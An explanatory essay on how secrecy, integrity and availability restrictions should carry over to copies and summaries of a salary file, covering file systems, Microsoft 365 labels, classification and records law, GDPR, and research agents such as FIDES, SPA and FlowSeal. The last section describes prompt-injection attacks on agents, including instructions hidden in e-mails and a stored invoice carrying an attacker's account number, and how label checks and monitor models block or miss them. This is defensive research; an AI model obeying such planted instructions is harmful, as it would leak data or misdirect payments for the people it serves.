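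Clio's labels also have three parts, and the availability part specifies who can deny access to the data. A ∨ B means either A or B can do so alone, and A ∧ B means they can do so only together. Anyone who can write to the server can corrupt what it holds, so an agent with write access to a backup belongs in the availability part of that backup's label, even if its user meant it only to add files.

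A valid signature doesn't show that a copy is current. Someone with access to the server could replace today's entry with last month's, which is also validly signed. Clio prevents this by including a version number in the encrypted data and rejecting any version older than the last one it read.

Quorums offer another way to get current data. *HAMRAZ*, by Li, Houshmand and Lesani, describes a tool that uses a program's three-part policies to calculate how many replicas it needs. In their example, Alice has seven servers, of which up to two may be compromised, and each operation on her data uses five. At least five servers are honest, so the data stays available. Any two groups of five share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 servers, and at most two of those are compromised. A reader therefore reaches at least one honest server that took part in the last update.

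An ordinary nightly backup has no such guarantee. If personnel enters twelve raises during the day, payroll.csv may hold the last good copy of them at five o'clock, even if the company has thirty older backups. Deleting the file then would lose the raises.

### Loss against leaks

If each host independently has a 1 per cent chance of losing its copy and a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the odds are the same as for the safe deposit boxes described earlier. The table also includes the case of two copies, to show the gain from each extra copy.

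| Copies | Chance of total loss | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.99% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.97% |

The second copy lowers the chance of loss by 0.99 percentage points and raises the chance of a leak by the same amount, so it is worth having if losing the file would be at least as bad as leaking it. The third copy lowers the chance of loss by only another 0.0099 points but raises the chance of a leak by another 0.98 points. On these figures, it is worth having only if a loss would be at least 99 times as bad as a leak. That may be true of a public archive but probably not of a salary table.

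Splitting the file can reduce both risks. If the company uses Shamir's method to make three pieces, any two of which rebuild the file, the chances of a loss and of a leak are each about 0.03 per cent. But the method depends on keeping the pieces apart. Mondal, Algehed and Arden (2023), in *Flow-limited authorization for consensus, replication, and secret sharing*, warn that a coding error could send both halves of a split password to the same host. An agent that gathered the pieces into one folder while tidying up would undo the protection in the same way.

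### Copies that fail together

The one-in-a-million figure depends on the hosts failing independently. Myers writes the opposite case as q₁ ∧ q₂ = q₁. Here q₁ never fails without q₂, so the probability that both fail is the same as the probability that q₁ fails.

Suppose the company puts all three copies on one storage volume, v, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing. The failure that destroys every copy is v ∧ v ∧ v, which is just v. The chance of total loss is back to at least 1 per cent, so the extra copies don't protect against a failure of the volume. They may still add to the risk of a leak. If each copy is in a folder with its own list of readers, and each folder has a 1 per cent chance of exposing its contents, the chance of a leak is still 2.97 per cent. Copies on the same volume do protect against an accidental edit to one of them.

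Separate hosts can fail together too. Suppose three hosts are otherwise independent, but one administrator's account can delete all three copies, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone misuses it. The chance of total loss is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001,

or about 1 in 1,000. That is roughly a thousand times the figure for fully independent hosts, and adding ten more copies under the same account would hardly change it. A single decryption key has the same effect, because losing it makes every encrypted backup unreadable at once.

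These connections can be hard to see from outside. In an example from Mondal and colleagues, a program asks two banks for a customer's balances so it can still pay a bill if one is unavailable. If both banks rely on the same replicas, the program is less reliable than its author expects. Similarly, a company that buys backups from two suppliers may find that both rent space in the same data centre.

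The agent can also be a shared point of failure. If it has permission to delete all three copies, one badly written clean-up command can remove them all, however far apart the hosts are. Giving the agent read-only access to at least one backup would remove that risk.

### What an agent may delete

Suppose host h₁ holds payroll.csv and a duplicate, payroll_test.csv, while host h₂ holds the nightly backup. All three files have the same contents. The company requires the data to survive the failure of either host. The agent has finished testing its bonus script and is about to clean up.

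The agent may delete the duplicate. As before, the company could lose the data only if both hosts failed. The deletion also removes one place from which the salaries could leak.

It may not delete the backup. Deleting it would lose no information straight away, because payroll.csv would still be there, but a failure of h₁ alone would then lose everything. The company would stop meeting its requirement as soon as the backup was gone, even if h₁ never failed. So although the rule mentions only payroll.csv, it also covers the backup, because the company uses the backup to comply.

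"Keep at least one good copy" is therefore only the minimum. It forbids an agent to delete the last good copy, whatever that copy's name or original purpose. If the owner also wants the data to survive the failure of a host, the agent must keep good copies on at least two hosts that fail independently.

The set of files the agent may delete can change without anyone touching the files. If h₁ fails overnight, the backup on h₂ becomes the last good copy. A scheduled job that then replaced it with an empty file would destroy the data, although the same job was harmless the night before. An availability rule therefore can't work as a fixed label on each copy, because whether a copy is expendable depends on the state of the others. A fixed label can work for confidentiality because the salaries are equally secret wherever they are stored.

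To apply the rule, an agent needs to know how many copies exist, whether they are current, and whether they can fail together. Counting file names can overstate the number of usable copies, because two hard links lead to a single file and a damaged backup may not open. The agent can check whether copies are current by comparing their contents, if it has permission to read them. Shared failures are often the hardest to rule out, because a file's path may not show which disk holds it, who else can delete it, or which key decrypts it.

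If the agent can't find these things out, it should leave the file alone and ask someone who knows where the backups are, who can usually settle the matter quickly. Keeping an unnecessary duplicate for another day uses a little disk space and slightly raises the risk of a leak, while deleting the last good copy may be impossible to undo. But the agent shouldn't keep every duplicate indefinitely, because the risk of a leak lasts as long as the copies do.

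## How file systems, document labels and law treat copies

Under the formal models, secrecy and distrust pass to whatever the agent makes from payroll.csv, an edit lock does not, and the agent must keep a backup for as long as the company relies on it. The rules for copies in operating systems, office software and law are messier than these. They are evidence of what people found workable for human staff and ordinary programs. They don't establish that an agent should behave the same way, partly because some are accidents of history and a human clerk usually knows why a file matters.

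### What a copied file keeps

A file can carry several protections at once, and an ordinary copy command keeps some of them and drops others.

| Protection | Purpose | Does an ordinary copy keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Windows permissions | Control who can read or change the file | No, the copy takes the new folder's permissions |
| Windows file encryption | Hides the contents from anyone without a key | Yes, or the copying fails |
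| Windows read-only attribute | Blocks edits until someone clears it | Yes |
| Linux read-only mode | Blocks edits until someone changes it | Yes, if the copy is a new file |
| Linux immutable flag | Blocks edits, deletion and renaming | No |
| Mark of the Web (Windows) | Warns that a file came from the internet | Yes, if the disk and the copying program support it |

The first row is the most worrying for confidentiality. Copying a file creates a new object, which inherits the permissions of the destination folder, according to Microsoft's *Examine permissions when copying and moving files*. Anyone who can read the source and write to the destination can make the copy. If an agent copies payroll.csv from the finance folder to one that the whole company can read, the whole company can read the salaries. Bell's star property would have blocked that write, but Windows doesn't compare the two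 folders. A USB stick formatted with the older FAT file system can't store permissions, so a copy on it has none.

This default suits a person who puts a file in a shared folder to share it, but an agent that needs somewhere to test a script doesn't intend to share it. Anyone who wants a copy to keep the original's permissions has to ask for that. For example, the Windows tool Robocopy copies data, attributes and timestamps by default, but copies security information only if the user adds a switch.

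Moving a file can also expose it. A move to another volume copies the file and deletes the original, so the file takes the new folder's permissions. Within one volume, Windows leaves the data in place and updates the pointers to it. Permissions set directly on the file then survive, but Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about permissions inherited from the old folder. According to the training page, the new folder's permissions replace them, while an older Microsoft support article, *How permissions are handled when you copy and move files and folders*, says the file keeps its original permissions. An agent would do better to check who can read the file after the move than to rely on either page.

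Encryption comes much closer to the rule that confidentiality covers every copy. According to Microsoft, when a program uses the CopyFile function on an encrypted file, Windows tries to encrypt the copy with the same keys, then with default keys. If neither works, the function fails without producing a copy.

### Edit locks

The strongest ordinary edit lock on Linux is the immutable flag. According to the manual page *chattr(1)*, nobody can edit, delete, rename or link to a file with this flag. An agent therefore can't get around the lock by giving the file a second name. Only the superuser, or a program with a particular privilege, can clear the flag.

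Copies don't inherit the flag. Pasche (2011), in *rsync -a doesn't copy ext3 attributes*, set it on a test file, copied the file with rsync's archive option, and found the flag only on the original. A Red Hat support note, *Unable to copy inode attributes across filesystems*, records the same complaint for copies within a single file system. Wong (2025), in *Immutable vs read-only for Windows compatibility*, confirmed on the Linux kernel mailing list that neither rsync nor the standard command cp -a preserves any flags of this type.

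That is how an edit lock should behave, but nobody seems to have chosen the behaviour for that reason. Pasche thought rsync should keep the flag, and Wong suggested talking to the maintainers about fixing cp. Another developer, Amir Goldstein, replied that cp should not start copying such flags unless the user asks for it. One practical reason to agree with Goldstein is that an agent could not even delete a test copy that had inherited the flag.

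Weaker edit locks can carry over to copies, so an edit lock doesn't always cover only the locked file. The manual for GNU's *cp*, the standard copying command on Linux, describes a copy as "completely independent of the original". But a new copy starts with the source's mode, the settings for who may read, write or run the file, so a read-only file normally produces a read-only copy. CopyFile on Windows also passes on the read-only attribute.

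However, these locks are easy to remove. On Linux, the agent owns the copy it made, so it can change the copy's mode. On Windows, as Pali Rohár pointed out in the discussion with Wong, anyone with permission to write a file's attributes can clear the read-only attribute. The agent can therefore unlock its copy without changing the lock on payroll.csv.

A copy can also have different readers even when its permission settings are the same. Suppose only the owner of payroll.csv and the group "finance" can read it. If an agent copies the file with a plain cp, the copy gets the same settings but normally belongs to the agent's own group. Members of that group can then read the salaries, and the finance group may not be able to read the copy.

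Locks also differ in how well they stop an edited copy from replacing the original. If the agent tries to copy payroll_test.csv over a read-only payroll.csv, CopyFile fails. On Linux, cp also fails if it can't open the destination for writing, but with the --force option it deletes the destination and creates it again. The company's payroll.csv would then contain test figures, even though the locked file was replaced rather than edited. The immutable flag prevents this because it also forbids deletion.

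Another Linux feature, fs-verity, locks a file and checks its contents. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it divides the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each. It then groups the hashes into blocks and hashes those, repeating until a single root hash remains. If payroll.csv were one mebibyte long, the usual settings would give 256 data blocks. Their hashes would fill two blocks, and the hashes of those two would fit into one. Changing a single salary on the disk would change one hash at each level, and reading that part of the file would fail.

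This protection doesn't carry over to a copy of the file or to a version restored from backup. That causes no trouble for a test duplicate, but the restored file may be the new payroll.csv. It has the right name and figures, and people rely on it again, but it is unlocked. The user presumably wanted the lock on whichever file the company uses for payroll, but the software applied it only to one object on one disk. Whoever restores the backup has to turn the lock back on, ideally after recomputing the fingerprint and comparing it with the one recorded for the original.

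### Marks of origin

The Mark of the Web is a simple integrity label. Stevens (2022), in *7-Zip & MoW*, describes it as an alternate data stream that browsers and e-mail programs add to files from the internet. An alternate data stream is extra data attached to a file on a Windows NTFS disk. Other programs can treat files with the mark cautiously. Word, for example, opens them in Protected View, a sandbox that limits what a malicious document can do.

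Microsoft's *CopyFile2 function (winbase.h)* describes a copying function that preserves alternate data streams but drops security attributes. When a program uses it to copy a downloaded spreadsheet, the copy therefore keeps the warning about where the file came from but loses the restrictions on who may read it.

The mark is harder to preserve with archives, because a file extracted from a ZIP archive is a new file that never had a mark of its own. No Longer Set's *Details about the Mark-of-the-Web (MOTW)*, a developer's article, compares two programs on the same marked archive. The unzip tool built into Windows passed the mark to the extracted file because its programmers had written special code for this. The popular program 7-Zip did not, though version 22.0 added the feature in 2022. Stevens notes that users had to turn it on.

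So a file made from a marked one gets the mark only if the program that writes it was designed to add it. If an agent reads figures from a marked spreadsheet and writes them to a new CSV file, the new file has no mark unless the agent's script adds one. Biba's rules would lower the new file's integrity level whichever program wrote it. Users can also remove the mark by unblocking a file, which amounts to an endorsement, but they don't have to check the file first.

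Losing a mark of distrust is more dangerous than losing a mark of trust. A downloaded file without its Mark of the Web looks like any local file, so Word opens it normally. But a program that relies on fs-verity treats a file without that protection as inauthentic, so it trusts an authentic copy that has lost the protection too little, and someone has to check the copy again. This supports the cautious version of inheritance, in which copies inherit restrictions but not marks of trust.

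### Sensitivity labels in Microsoft 365

Microsoft has explicit rules for text that an AI system derives from protected documents. Its Purview software lets a company put sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" on files and e-mails. A label can also encrypt a file and limit what each reader may do with it. When the assistant Copilot writes something from labelled sources, the result takes the most restrictive of their labels, according to Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs*. According to the same guidance, agents could otherwise turn labelled content into unlabelled text that other security software would let through. Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* extends the requirement to agents that put excerpts, summaries or whole files into their responses.

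This confidentiality rule applies to derivatives as well as copies. If payroll.csv were a labelled spreadsheet, Copilot's summary of average pay by team would get the same label, whether a team had forty members or one.

If the document that receives the text already has a label, the higher-priority label applies. An inherited label can therefore replace a lower-priority one that a person chose by hand, which Microsoft notes is unlike its other automatic labelling. If Copilot can't apply the inherited label, for instance because the destination is read-only, it doesn't add the text. If a user may view an encrypted document but not copy from it, Copilot gives them a link to the original instead of a summary.

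Choosing the highest-priority label can admit more readers than the join Denning described. In the earlier example, one document is open to A, B and C and another to B, C and D, so the join admits only B and C. If the company has ranked the second document's label higher, a summary of both gets that label, and D may read anything the summary reveals from the first document. A single ranking works well when each higher label admits a subset of the readers below it, but departments' labels often overlap, with each admitting some readers the other excludes.

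Some of the documented exceptions matter less because they fail safely. Copilot can't open documents protected with Double Key Encryption, which Microsoft intends for a company's most sensitive data. When users have set a document's encryption permissions themselves, label inheritance doesn't work, but Copilot also won't send the content to a new document.

In other cases the content goes through without its label:

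- A label on a whole team or SharePoint site does not pass to the items inside it, so a summary of channel messages from a "Confidential" team has no label.
- Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, so someone can copy a meeting's chat into a new document that inherits nothing.
- A label on a meeting invitation covers the text but not the date or the recipients. A title such as "Redundancies, June" might be safe in the body of the message while the list of people invited gave the subject away.
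- Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat doesn't recognise labels on data from outside sources that a company has connected to it, such as the reporting tool Power BI.

The team label fails to protect copies for much the same reason as a Windows folder's permissions. Both apply to the container, so content copied out of it loses the protection. If a manager pastes ten salaries into a chat in the "Confidential" team, nothing in Copilot's summary of the chat marks them as confidential.

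Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, checks whether the person asking may extract the content, but not whether everyone else in the channel may. It could summarise payroll figures in front of colleagues who can't open the file. The agent warns the person asking, and administrators can switch it off. Microsoft documents these limits, which are separate from any faults in the service.

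### Classified documents

American officials have copied secrecy markings from one document to another by hand for decades. Classification still rests almost entirely on executive orders rather than statutes, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). Executive Order 13526, from 2009, requires officials to carry the markings over. The Information Security Oversight Office issued detailed regulations under it the next year, in the National Archives' *Classified National Security Information* (2010).

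The order requires anyone who paraphrases, restates or incorporates classified information in a new document to carry forward the relevant markings. If the document draws on several sources, it must stay classified for the longest period that applies to any of them, and its author must attach a list of the sources. This provenance record lets a later reader trace why the document is classified.

Photocopying a classified document doesn't count as derivative classification. There is little need for it to, because the markings are on the page and are copied with the text. Windows stores permissions outside the file's contents, so an ordinary copy can lose them. A heading inside payroll.csv that read "Confidential: personnel only" would survive copying, but it would not stop anyone from opening the file.

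The order is more discriminating than Copilot because it requires authors to mark which portions of a document are classified. Someone who takes only an unclassified paragraph from a secret report need not mark the new document secret, though this relies on the author's judgement about what the paragraph reveals. The order is also stricter than any join, because several unclassified facts can become classified together if the combination reveals something that none of them reveals alone. The average salaries for May and June similarly reveal one person's pay only when combined. A join of unclassified labels is always unclassified, so a program that only combined labels would miss such cases.

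Officials make far more classification decisions by carrying existing markings forward than by setting new ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute gives official figures for 2017 of 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original. The oversight office has not published government-wide totals since, because the data from agencies was so poor. The institute, which campaigns for more openness, argues that officials over-classify and that agencies often disagree about what needs protection. The ratio doesn't prove over-classification, since one secret can properly appear in hundreds of documents.

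Its account of declassification is more relevant to anyone planning to give agents inherited labels. The National Archives can't declassify another agency's records by itself and must refer them to the agency that produced them. That agency may refer parts to several more, and releases can stall for decades. This is the decentralized label model in practice, since each owner can loosen only its own restriction. Inheritance has scaled to tens of millions of decisions a year, but declassification has fallen far behind.

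### Convenience copies and lost evidence

Records law is mostly about availability, since its purpose is to keep evidence of what the government did. The statutory definition of a federal record, as published by GovInfo, excludes duplicate copies kept "only for convenience". According to the National Archives' *Federal Records Management*, officials may destroy a record only with the approval of the Archivist of the United States. They don't need approval to destroy a convenience copy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009), agencies should purge these copies once nobody needs them for reference.

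Whether a copy is a federal record depends on its use, so two identical copies can both be records. Suppose a payroll office keeps a salary table to pay staff, and an investigations office keeps the same table in a case file. Each copy may document different official business, so an agent that deleted one as a duplicate to save space could destroy a federal record. Keeping at least one good copy is not enough, because the law also protects evidence of who had the information and what they did with it.

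Drafts can also become records. Preliminary notes qualify if an official has circulated them for comment or action and they contain unique information that helps to explain a decision. For example, a convenience copy of payroll.csv might become a record once a manager has written the reasons for each raise in the margin and circulated it for approval. Under the regulations, marking a document "personal" doesn't change its status if someone used it for public business. When officials can't tell whether something is a record, they must treat it as one.

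Confidentiality rules still apply to a copy after the duty to preserve it has ended. The regulations that let an agency destroy a convenience copy also forbid departing employees from taking it home without approval, and they separately restrict removing classified information and information protected by privacy law. An agent could therefore be allowed to delete a duplicate but not to send it to anyone.

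Courts also take surviving copies into account. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party to a lawsuit fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information it should have kept, and loses the information as a result. A judge may impose measures only if further discovery, the process in which the parties obtain evidence, can't restore or replace the information. If a company deletes payroll.csv during a wage dispute but its accountant has the same table, the rule's penalties don't apply.

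If the lost information can't be replaced, a judge who finds that the loss hurt the other side may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge may order the harshest measures, such as telling a jury to presume that the missing information was unfavourable, only after finding that the party that lost it meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

This comes close to requiring only one good copy, but an agent should not read it as permission to delete the others. The rule limits the penalty after a loss, while the duty to preserve applies before it, when nobody knows whether the accountant's copy is complete. If the dispute is about when someone changed a salary, a copy with the right figures but new timestamps may not be enough.

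### Erasure and correction

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person require an organisation to erase personal data about them in certain circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs it or has processed it unlawfully. The right applies to the data, not just to the file where it was first stored, and the article's list of exceptions does not include backups. If a former employee, Dana, makes a valid request, the organisation must delete her row from both payroll.csv and the duplicate.

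The company also has a weaker duty regarding copies that others hold. It must pass on Dana's request, but it doesn't have to guarantee that every copy is erased. If the company has made the data public, it must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other organisations processing the data that Dana wants them to erase any links to it and any copies of it. Article 19 separately requires the company to notify each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

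How the law treats a derivative depends on what it reveals. The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The average pay of a team of forty usually wouldn't be personal data, but the average for a team of one would be. Copilot would put the same label on both. The legal test is closer to what people want from confidentiality, but it is much harder to automate, because an agent would have to work out what readers could infer from each summary. Erasing information from everything software has derived from it is a separate technical problem.

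Erasure can also conflict with a duty to keep data. Article 17 makes exceptions for data that an organisation is legally required to process or needs for legal claims. If Dana is suing over unpaid wages, her salary history may be evidence the company has to preserve. An agent told only to "erase Dana's data" can't tell from the file that this conflict exists, so it should ask before deleting anything it can't restore.

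Article 19 applies to corrections as well as erasures, which complicates the idea that integrity rules about a file apply only to that file. If the company finds that it recorded Dana's salary wrongly and corrects payroll.csv, it must also tell the pension provider it sent the old figure to. The provider's copy is a separate object that the company can't edit, but the people who rely on it need the right number. A test copy with invented salaries needs no such correction.

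Restoring a backup can undo erasures and corrections. If the company restores a version of payroll.csv from before Dana's request, her erased row comes back, along with any wrong salaries the company has corrected since. The company therefore needs a separate list of erasures and corrections to reapply after each restore. That list should identify Dana without repeating the data she asked the company to erase.

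## Experiments with confidentiality and integrity labels in AI agents

When Copilot summarises a labelled document, Purview puts a label on the summary. Agents also act on what they read, for example by paying a bill or changing a file, so researchers have built agents that check labels before every action. Most of this work is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions, such as to forward the salary table, in an e-mail or something else the agent will read. The experiments therefore test integrity labels more often than confidentiality labels, although most of the systems can handle both.

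### How an agent carries labels

Microsoft researchers presented one of these systems, FIDES, in 2025, and Kolluri and colleagues later built their own agent on top of it. Suppose a user asks FIDES to read the latest e-mail from the pension provider and send the finance team a summary. In its simplest form, the method has four steps, which the agent repeats until it finishes the task:

1. Label each input. The user's request counts as trusted and public. The body of the e-mail counts as untrusted, because an outsider wrote it, and its permitted readers are its sender and recipients.
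2. Pass the labels through the model. The conversation so far has one label, the join of the labels of everything in it, and whatever the model writes next gets that label too.
3. Check the labels before each tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make it. A message may go out only if every recipient may read the data behind it.
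4. Pass the labels through the tool. The result gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have written to gets the same label.

Because of the last step, a copy of payroll.csv keeps the original's restrictions even if the agent gives it a different name. An ordinary program checks the agent's actions, so an attacker can't bypass the check by persuading the model that an action is harmless.

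With these steps alone, once the agent had read the pension e-mail, the whole conversation would count as untrusted, and the agent could take no consequential action for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by storing the e-mail's text in a variable and showing the model that plans the work only the variable's name. The model can pass that variable to a tool, and the program fills in the text, with its original label, when it makes the call.

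To summarise the e-mail, FIDES passes the variable to a second model that has no tools. It stores the summary in another variable, which is also untrusted. Hidden instructions in the e-mail could still spoil the summary, for instance by making the second model return an empty one, but they couldn't change which tools the planning model calls.

Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on what the e-mail says. The model can open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted. Alternatively, the second model can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the e-mail asks for a meeting. An attacker who controls the e-mail then controls only one bit of what the planning model reads. A company may decide that this answer is safe enough to act on, which is a limited form of endorsement.

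FIDES doesn't provide full noninterference. It tracks data as it moves, but someone who can see which tools the agent called may still learn something from the choice, just as the colleague in the earlier example learned from a missing note. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every public action once the agent had read anything secret.

### What the checks cost FIDES

FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace, where attackers have planted instructions in e-mails, web pages and files. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, after the developers set aside cases that the benchmark misjudged. Hiding untrusted text without checking labels reduced this to 21. With label checks on, no attack succeeded, even against the ordinary agent, which hid nothing. The checks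 therefore provide the security, and hiding text mainly lets the agent keep doing its work while they are on.

The table gives the share of tasks completed, without attacks, using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time.

| Setting | No label checks | Label checks, nothing hidden | FIDES (label checks and hiding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
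| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Hiding data in variables restores much of the task completion lost to the checks, except in travel, where many tools may run in an untrusted conversation anyway as long as no confidential data leaks. Some of the remaining gap comes from models that use the variables badly. In travel, FIDES completed 41 per cent of tasks with GPT-4o and 68 per cent with o1, so current models would probably do better still. Some of the gap is also intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent when the file is untrusted.

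Hiding text can also affect the quality of an agent's decisions. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but not the descriptions, which FIDES had hidden. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. This counted as a success on the benchmark, and the labels were correct, but a person would probably have read the description first.

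Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to label checks. An agent without label checks usually has to ask a person before each consequential action, whereas an agent with them has to ask only when an action fails a check. They therefore measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents using o3-mini finished without any human approval. An ordinary agent finished 24.3 per cent, the same agent with label checks 35.5 per cent, and FIDES 50.1 per cent. Their own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1 per cent.

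Prudentia does better because its planning model is given the labels and rules and can look for a plan that complies. It can also prompt the user for endorsement when that would save effort. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, for example, the user can vouch for the e-mail once instead of approving ten separate actions. These figures assume that the user approves every legitimate action and stops every malicious one, though Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that frequent prompts make people careless.

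The tests also used a weaker confidentiality rule than requiring every recipient to have permission to read the data. An agent could send data to someone outside the list of readers if it decided to do so in a trusted conversation, because the designers assume that the user then intended the release. This is reasonable protection against outsiders, but it does not stop an agent that has seen only trusted text from mistakenly adding a contractor to the recipients of a salary report.

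### Why a model's output is hard to label

In an ordinary program, the code shows which inputs affect a result. For example, a spreadsheet formula that averages cells C2 to C41 uses only those forty cells. A language model has no comparable formula showing which parts of the prompt affected its answer. Most current models are transformers, which connect each new word to the earlier text through attention, a set of weights on each position in that text. Typically, every piece of text in the prompt gets some weight, so any of it may have influenced the answer.

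Small attention weights can't be ignored either. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a small change to a piece of text can affect the output only through the model's attention to that text. They also prove that a piece of text can decide the output even when the model gives it little attention. The safe course is therefore to give the output the labels of everything in the prompt, which causes label creep.

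Xu and colleagues tested how often conservative labelling is wrong. They took prompts from open-source programs in 2,103 families of code repositories, filled them with plausible values and ran them on four models. Between 12 and 14 per cent of the inputs left no visible trace in the output, so conservative labelling is right about most inputs. But a single unnecessary label can block an action, and if the agent saves the output and reads it again later, the label spreads to the next thing it writes.

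### Labelling only the inputs that mattered

An early remedy tests whether the model needed the restricted documents at all. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe how this works. Suppose a user asks how many people work in the design team, and the agent has found both payroll.csv and an unsigned e-mail on the subject. The system first generates an answer y from the full set of documents C. It then removes the untrusted e-mail, leaving a smaller set S, and measures how well S alone predicts the same answer. If U is the measure of prediction, the e-mail was unnecessary when

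U(y | C) − U(y | S) ≤ λ,

where λ is the loss that the operator is willing to accept. In that case, the system discards the first answer, runs the model again on S alone, and returns the new answer with the label "trusted".

The second run keeps the label accurate because the model writes its answer without the e-mail. If the test of influence was wrong, the answer is worse, but nothing in it came from the e-mail. One small implicit flow remains, since the e-mail may affect whether the system runs the model again.

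Siddiqui and colleagues tried this on 40 short agent conversations, in 20 of which a better label was possible. The system found it in 17 cases with a small Llama-2 model and in 19 with a larger one. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 cases with the small model and 16 with the larger one. A set of news articles was harder, and the small model improved the label in about 57 per cent of the cases where this was possible. In about 23 per cent of the cases where it loosened a label, it left out a document that the answer needed. These models are now very old, but the guarantee comes from the second run and doesn't depend on the model. The method needs extra computing, which can grow quickly when documents have many different labels.

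Sightline, the tool that Xu and colleagues built, measures the attention from the output to each input, without generating the answer again. A small classifier trained on labelled examples then estimates which inputs the output really used. The developers set the threshold so that the tool misses, on average, no more than a chosen share of the true flows. With that share at 1 per cent, Sightline removed between 43.9 and 65.6 per cent of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. It took at most a fifth of a second per call. Having a commercial model judge the inputs took about 13 seconds and cost about four cents for each one.

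Xu and colleagues also replayed 120 decisions by an agent under attack on AgentDojo, this time allowing a miss rate of up to 5 per cent. Sightline removed 50.0 per cent of the label creep and missed 3.9 per cent of the true flows. They then applied a rule like the one in FIDES, which blocks any consequential call that carries an untrusted label. The rule blocked all 34 attack calls in the test.

That is encouraging, but 34 calls is a small sample. Even if Sightline missed one attack call in twelve, a test of this size would show no misses about one time in twenty. The test is also easier to pass for integrity than it would be for confidentiality. An attack call that draws on three untrusted sources stays blocked if Sightline keeps any one of their labels, but confidentiality requires keeping every label. If a report draws on payroll.csv, the staff directory and the minutes of a meeting, losing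 the label from payroll.csv could expose the salaries to anyone allowed to read the other two.

### Planning before reading

Another way to limit label creep is to finish planning before the agent reads anything untrusted. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which the planning model writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. A separate program then calculates the label that each step's result will have and rejects the plan if any step would break a rule. The planning model never reads the results, so they can't change the plan.

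SPA also keeps labels on data that the agent saves for later. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. The planning model sees only a description of what the agent stored, so any instructions hidden in the invoice don't affect the model. However, a sensible plan would still send the money to the attacker's account. SPA rejects the payment because the stored invoice, like any summary made from it, still has its untrusted label.

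SPA tracks some implicit flows that FIDES doesn't. If a plan includes the step "if the e-mail mentions a raise, update payroll.csv", SPA gives the update the e-mail's untrusted label, even if none of the e-mail's text goes into the file.

This strictness reduced the number of tasks SPA completed when Girrens and Wang ran it on AgentDojo with gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. Without the label checks, SPA completed 53.0 per cent of tasks, and 0.4 per cent of attacks succeeded. With the checks on, it completed 29.0 per cent of tasks, and no attacks succeeded. About half of all runs ended when a plan failed the label check, typically because it passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data.

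The checks stopped four of 949 attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The benchmark measures the lost tasks much better than the security benefit, so the tradeoff may be better than these figures suggest. Most of its attacks plant instructions, which planning first already defeats. The invoice attack needs only a false account number, not instructions, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their tests provide little evidence about attacks that remain in storage until a later request.

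Another experiment split the AgentDojo tasks into series of requests, so that later requests depended on stored results. The label checks reduced task completion from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent. Without the checks, showing the stored values to the planning model raised completion only from 62.5 to 65.9 per cent. So most of the loss comes from refusing to act on untrusted data, and an agent can keep labelled copies out of its planning while completing only slightly fewer tasks.

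### Permission from every source

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) focuses on confidentiality. Its system, FlowSeal, keeps a register of sensitive records that lists each record's owner and permitted recipients. A program outside the model monitors every tool call and logs which records the agent has read. When the agent writes a summary, FlowSeal registers it as a derived record that inherits the restrictions of all its sources, so a summary of two records may go only to someone authorised to receive both.

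The number of permissions this requires depends on what counts as a record. Computing the average pay of a team of forty takes forty permissions if the company registers each salary separately, with the employee as its owner, but only one if it registers payroll.csv as a single record belonging to the personnel department.

FlowSeal uses a separate model to check each message before it is sent to a recipient whom the owner has neither approved nor banned. The model compares the message with the protected records but has no access to the agent's conversation. It outputs only "safe" or "blocked", and it must block anything that reveals, confirms or paraphrases a record. In effect, it automates declassification decisions. FlowSeal's confidentiality proof therefore holds only when the model is correct, and Shim and colleagues report that it sometimes misses reworded information.

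In the paper's tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 per cent of the sensitive items, depending on the attack. Against one attack, it leaked 0.5 per cent, while five defences that relied on prompting a model leaked between 31.8 and 89.9 per cent. FlowSeal completed 72.4 per cent of ordinary tasks, slightly fewer than the best alternative, which completed 75.9 per cent.

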